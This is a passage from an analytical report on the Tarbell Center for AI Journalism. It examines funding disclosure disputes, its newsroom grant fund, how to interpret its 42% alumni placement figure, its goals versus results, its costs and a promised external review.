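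A dispute in November 2026 raised the further question of how long the duty to disclose should last. The New York Times had just hired Jasmine Sun, who had received a Tarbell grant, as an opinion writer on AI. On the day Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the newspaper published her article about what the company's employees believe. As 凤凰网 reported, the article did not mention that Sun had received $50,000 earlier that year from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. It did not mention the Tarbell grant either.

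Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for a different article, an August story about data centres that disclosed the funding. That is a good answer about Tarbell's own grant, and there is no direct evidence that any investor influenced Sun's piece. The Omidyar money was the closer conflict of interest. Still, a reader could reasonably want to know about Tarbell's support only three months later. The same question of disclosure will arise when former fellows take staff jobs and report on Tarbell's donors.

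Tarbell also publishes opinions of its own through *Transformer*, whose editor called on November 9 for the resignation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Transformer* names Coefficient as its main funder on its ethics page, so readers could find the connection. The newsrooms that host fellows have no part in such articles, but the articles make it harder for Tarbell to present itself as a funder with no view on the companies its fellows cover.

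### The fund for newsrooms

With the $10 million fund that Tarbell announced in October 2026, these questions apply to whole teams as well as individual reporters. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. If Tarbell spends the money by the end of 2027 as planned, the fund will cost about twice as much as the fellowship over the same period.

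Roush says grant recipients make all editorial decisions, but Tarbell has published a list of priority subjects. These are accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents involving AI, developments in China, effects on jobs, and AI's "transformative potential", which could include stories about benefits. A newsroom that wants a grant has a reason to propose work on these subjects before any editor assigns a story. Tarbell therefore has more influence over what a grant-funded team covers than over what a fellow does once in a newsroom.

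A grant-funded team can also be harder to give up than a fellow. When a fellow's placement ends, the host loses a reporter it never paid for. An outlet that has used grant money to hire permanent staff or launch a show may have to cut jobs if Tarbell does not renew the grant. Its editors will know that when they consider a critical story about Tarbell's donors, even though the firewall would still forbid a donor from complaining.

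The first two grants went to NPR and the show "Machine Gods", which both already had ties to Tarbell. NPR is a partner newsroom and also works with the show. Kevin Roose, one of the show's presenters, has spoken to Tarbell's fellows. Another presenter, Casey Newton, founded Platformer, which Tarbell had announced as a host for 2025. Many funders might have chosen these experienced journalists, and the ties do not show favouritism, but the ties are a reason for Tarbell to explain how it chooses among applicants. Applications are open until December 11, 2026.

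## Alumni careers and progress against Tarbell's goals

The fellowship pays for reporting and also aims to produce people who go on working as journalists. Tarbell has published one figure on this second aim. In a September 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center said that 42% of its full-time alumni had so far moved into journalism roles at leading outlets. The others were freelancing, had accepted 12-month extensions funded by Tarbell, or had taken what it called impactful roles outside journalism. It did not give the number of alumni, the size of each group, or how long after the program it had checked.

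### What the 42% probably means

Tarbell's 42% very probably means five people in jobs out of the 12 full-time fellows in the first two cohorts (five in 2023 and seven in 2024). Twelve is the smallest group in which a whole number of people rounds to 42%. Tarbell counted 25 placements in the same appeal, but 16 of those presumably belonged to the 2025 cohort, whose members were just arriving in newsrooms. The remaining nine can't produce 42%, since four of nine is 44% and three is 33%.

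The three alumni beyond those nine are probably fellows whom Tarbell left out of its placement total.

With so few people, one more job would have raised the rate to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 33%. On its Every.org page, Tarbell also applied the 42% to "fellowship alumni", omitting "full-time". If the other two members of the first cohort had no such jobs, the rate for the whole cohort would have been 36%.

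The alumni on extensions are hard to classify because they had finished their nine months, but Tarbell was still paying them and their hosts had not yet had to decide whether to hire them. If two of the 12 were on extensions, five of the other ten (50%) had found jobs. The next figure will have the same problem, because Tarbell also offered extensions to the 2025 cohort.

Tarbell did not define "leading outlets" either. It used the same phrase for its placements, and its examples there ranged from Time to Lawfare, a specialist site on law and national security, so a job at a small but respected publication would probably count. The figure also covers journalism jobs of any kind, which is a bigger limitation. Tarbell did not recruit the first cohort only to cover AI, and it has not said how many of the five now do.

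Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, has a much higher rate. According to its *Insights*, 92% of those who finished in 2025 stayed in journalism, up from 87% the year before. The two programs' rates are not comparable, because Report for America does not require the job to be at a leading outlet. If Tarbell also counted freelancers and people on extensions, its rate could be anywhere from 42% to about 90%. Report for America is clearer about timing, since it checks every October, about three months after the latest graduates finish.

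Tarbell does not appear to have updated its 42% figure for alumni with jobs at leading outlets. In its job advertisement from early 2026, the Tarbell Center mentioned "strong outcomes to date" without giving a number. An update would be more informative now, because the 2025 cohort's placements ended in May 2026, which should have raised the number of full-time alumni to about 28. For the share to stay near 42%, about seven of the 16 new alumni would need jobs at leading outlets.

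### Named alumni

The figure is hard to check against individual careers because Tarbell did not say which of the six fellows it named in its appeal had finished or whether their hosts had hired them.

Aisha Down, who was still at The Guardian in August 2026, is the most promising case, but she may have been on a fellowship extension. It is also unclear whether the Los Angeles Times has taken over Nilesh Christopher's salary, or The Verge Elissa Welle's, because bylines don't show who pays a reporter.

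Shakeel Hashim and Nathaniel Popper have clearer career histories, but they came through Tarbell's residencies and so should not be part of the 42%.

Tarbell could clear up most of this by publishing its alumni's current roles by name, along with when it last checked and who pays each salary. Anyone could then work out the rate. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI) publishes its graduates' current roles by name, such as Congress reporter at Politico and state politics reporter at the Houston Chronicle.

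### Goals and results

Tarbell's goals have changed along with its size. In 2023, Training for Good, which then ran the fellowship, expected to move two to four journalists into full-time roles at major outlets that year, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's profile *Training for Good*. It hoped they would improve public discussion of AI and "encourage the adoption of effective regulation". Tarbell's latest call for applicants is further from advocacy. According to *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026), the aim is now to train and fund AI reporters and give newsrooms the capacity to cover the technology.

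The new wording also makes success easier to reach. A fellow who later leaves journalism would have counted as a failure under the 2023 goal, but still contributes to the new one by adding to a newsroom's capacity from the first day of the placement.

| Goal | Set | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four journalists in full-time jobs at major outlets in 2023 | 2023 | Probably five jobs across two cohorts by September 2025 | Unknown |
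| 1,000 stories by 2029 | About 2024 | Tarbell replaced it with a larger goal | Unknown |
| 10,000 stories by 2030 | 2025 | No published running total | Unknown; not yet due |
| 20 fellows in 2026 | 2025 | 20, in the job advertisement of early 2026 | Unknown, but probably met |
| Five senior fellows in 2026 | 2025 | No published count | Unknown |
| Five or more partners of the rank of the Washington Post, Wall Street Journal and Financial Times | 2025 | CBS News, CNBC, NPR and USA Today among the partners | Unknown |
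| $500,000 in grants to newsrooms in 2026 | 2025 | $730,000 awarded to NPR and "Machine Gods" | Met |

Tarbell has clearly met only one of its goals, which was for its grants program. Its 2023 goal of two to four jobs equaled 40% to 80% of that year's five full-time fellows. The later figure of 42% is near the bottom of that range, but it combines two cohorts and may include jobs that fellows found long after they finished.

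Tarbell's first story target, on an Every.org page titled *Tarbell* from about 2024, was to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029. It also wanted to grow tenfold within five years, to match the size and impact of the Pulitzer Center, a much larger funder of journalism. By September 2025 it had raised the story target to 10,000 by 2030. Tarbell did not explain the change or define a supported story in the documents that give these targets.

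Whether the goal is ambitious depends on that definition. If each fellow published two articles a week during a 39-week placement, the 16 fellows of 2025 would produce about 1,250 articles, passing the original five-year target in nine months. Thirty fellows a year would produce about 2,300, so Tarbell could come close to 10,000 in four years just by filling its places. If "high-quality" excludes routine news, the target is much harder to reach, and someone has to judge which articles qualify.

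Story targets also don't measure whether anything changed after publication. Tarbell claimed one such change in its 2026 job advertisement, saying that an investigation of the chatbot company Character.AI led to age-related protections on the company's platform. Tarbell did not name the reporter or the outlet, or say whether the fellowship or a grant had paid for the work.

Whether Tarbell met its partnership goal depends on what it meant by "tier 1". None of the three newspapers it gave as examples appears in the published lists of fellows' hosts. An editor might well consider them comparable to some of the partners the Tarbell Center displayed in October 2026, and Bloomberg and The Guardian had already hosted fellows when Tarbell set the goal.

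The number of senior fellows will be hard to compare between years because the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has since raised the experience requirement. For 2026, it accepted experience in either journalism or AI, so an AI researcher new to reporting could have qualified.

### Cost and the counterfactual

Tarbell expects its total budget to grow from $4 million in 2025 to $14 million by 2027. The fellowship's share, at least $3.5 million, comes to about $117,000 for each of 30 fellows. If 42% of them went on to jobs at leading outlets, the fellowship would cost about $280,000 per job.

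That calculation undervalues Tarbell because most of the money also pays for nine months of reporting, which is valuable whatever the fellow does next. It is more useful for comparing cohorts. Pay per fellow has roughly doubled since the first two cohorts, so more than 80% of fellows would have to find such jobs to keep fellowship pay per job the same.

Higher pay may improve alumni's employment rate by attracting more experienced people to the fellowship. But experienced journalists are more likely to have found good jobs without Tarbell, so the employment rate could rise even if the fellowship has a smaller effect on careers.

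In a late-2022 account of its first year, Training for Good treated the number of career changes as only a rough proxy for success. It also planned to estimate how much the program changed the expected impact of a fellow's whole career, and to count only the part of that change due to its own actions. By that method, a fellow who would have got the same job anyway adds nothing, while one who would otherwise have left journalism could add a lot, though Training for Good would share the credit with others, such as the editor who made the hire.

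Estimates like these involve a great deal of guesswork, since nobody can observe the career a fellow would have had without the fellowship. But they at least address the right question, which is how much the fellowship changed alumni's careers. The 42% figure doesn't measure this, because it would be the same even if all five alumni in jobs would have been hired anyway.

### Outside opinions

Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to addressing what would have happened without the fellowship when he doubted that people trying to report on AI need fellowships. In the same review, which Manifund reproduces with a confidence rating of "medium", he credited Tarbell with sponsoring "at least one person" who went on to do good work. He was judging mainly as a reader who never runs short of technology news. Tarbell had estimated on its earlier fundraising page that there were only a few dozen full-time AI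 reporters. Both could be right, because reporters who do not specialise in AI can produce plenty of technology news.

Marius Hobbhahn's praise for the fellows is based on more direct experience. He stressed that by "better" articles he did not mean articles that reflected his opinion. But he was describing a handful of reporters who had chosen to contact him, the head of an AI safety organisation, and he gave no examples that a reader could check.

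Marcus Abramovitch, who had spoken to Crosson for about an hour and a half, worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, but admitted he had done few calculations. He also called Hobbhahn's support "a great sign", so the two favourable opinions are not independent. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, another commenter on the appeal, found Tarbell's numbers "quite impressive", but he too was reacting to figures that Tarbell had chosen and left largely undefined.

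Hobbhahn and Abramovitch also donated to Tarbell through Manifund's donation site. In September 2026, Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised there because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### The promised review

In its 2022 account, Training for Good announced an external review of the whole organisation for the second half of 2023, partly to guard against its own motivated reasoning, and said it would publish the review by default. By the time of the Charity Entrepreneurship profile, it planned to review its other fellowship, on European technology policy, in October 2023 and follow up on Tarbell in March 2024. It intended to give donors the full review and make as much of it public as possible.

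No review of the Tarbell Fellowship appears to be public. In 2023, Training for Good used the Effective Altruism Forum for calls for applicants, job advertisements and careers advice. By mid-2026, the Tarbell Center had posted there only twice under its own name, both times to invite applications. Donors may have seen a private review, or there may never have been one.

According to the 2022 account, Training for Good tried about seven programs in its first year and dropped six because it had spread itself too thin. It kept its European policy fellowship, which had placed seven people in think tanks. It wanted to find out whether the same combination of stipend, training and placement would work in other careers, and Tarbell was one of its attempts. The model appealed to the organisers partly because they expected to see within about six months whether fellows were getting full-time job offers.

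Training for Good was also willing to criticise its own programs. It judged a pilot course for grantmakers largely unsuccessful, for example, probably because most participants had no grants to make. It said it would use its reviews to decide whether to expand, maintain or close each program, and whether to favour policy over journalism. Tarbell has since expanded greatly, but neither organisation has published the comparison meant to inform that choice. Tarbell has also changed the fellowship's subject, course, pay and selection process, usually announcing the new terms in a call for applicants without explaining what had been wrong with the old ones.

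Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes two grants totalling $461,069 for the sister program and general running costs, but does not assess earlier results.

A useful evaluation would compare the careers and coverage of fellows and near-miss finalists. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, from the same community, used a control group to assess a training program for future leaders. Tarbell has a ready comparison group in the candidates it thought good enough to put forward for newsroom interviews but who did not get a place. It could ask both groups, one year and three years after placements end, whether they work in journalism and for whom, whether they cover AI, and who pays them.

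Tarbell could also ask each host whether it still employed an AI reporter after the free placement ended. That would test the newer goal of building newsroom capacity, and the answer could be yes even if the fellow had moved on.

Editors may turn down the candidates who were least likely to succeed anyway, which would make the fellowship look more effective than it is. The groups are also small. If seven of 16 fellows and three of 16 runners-up had jobs at leading outlets, the difference could easily be due to chance, so Tarbell would need to combine several cohorts before drawing a conclusion.
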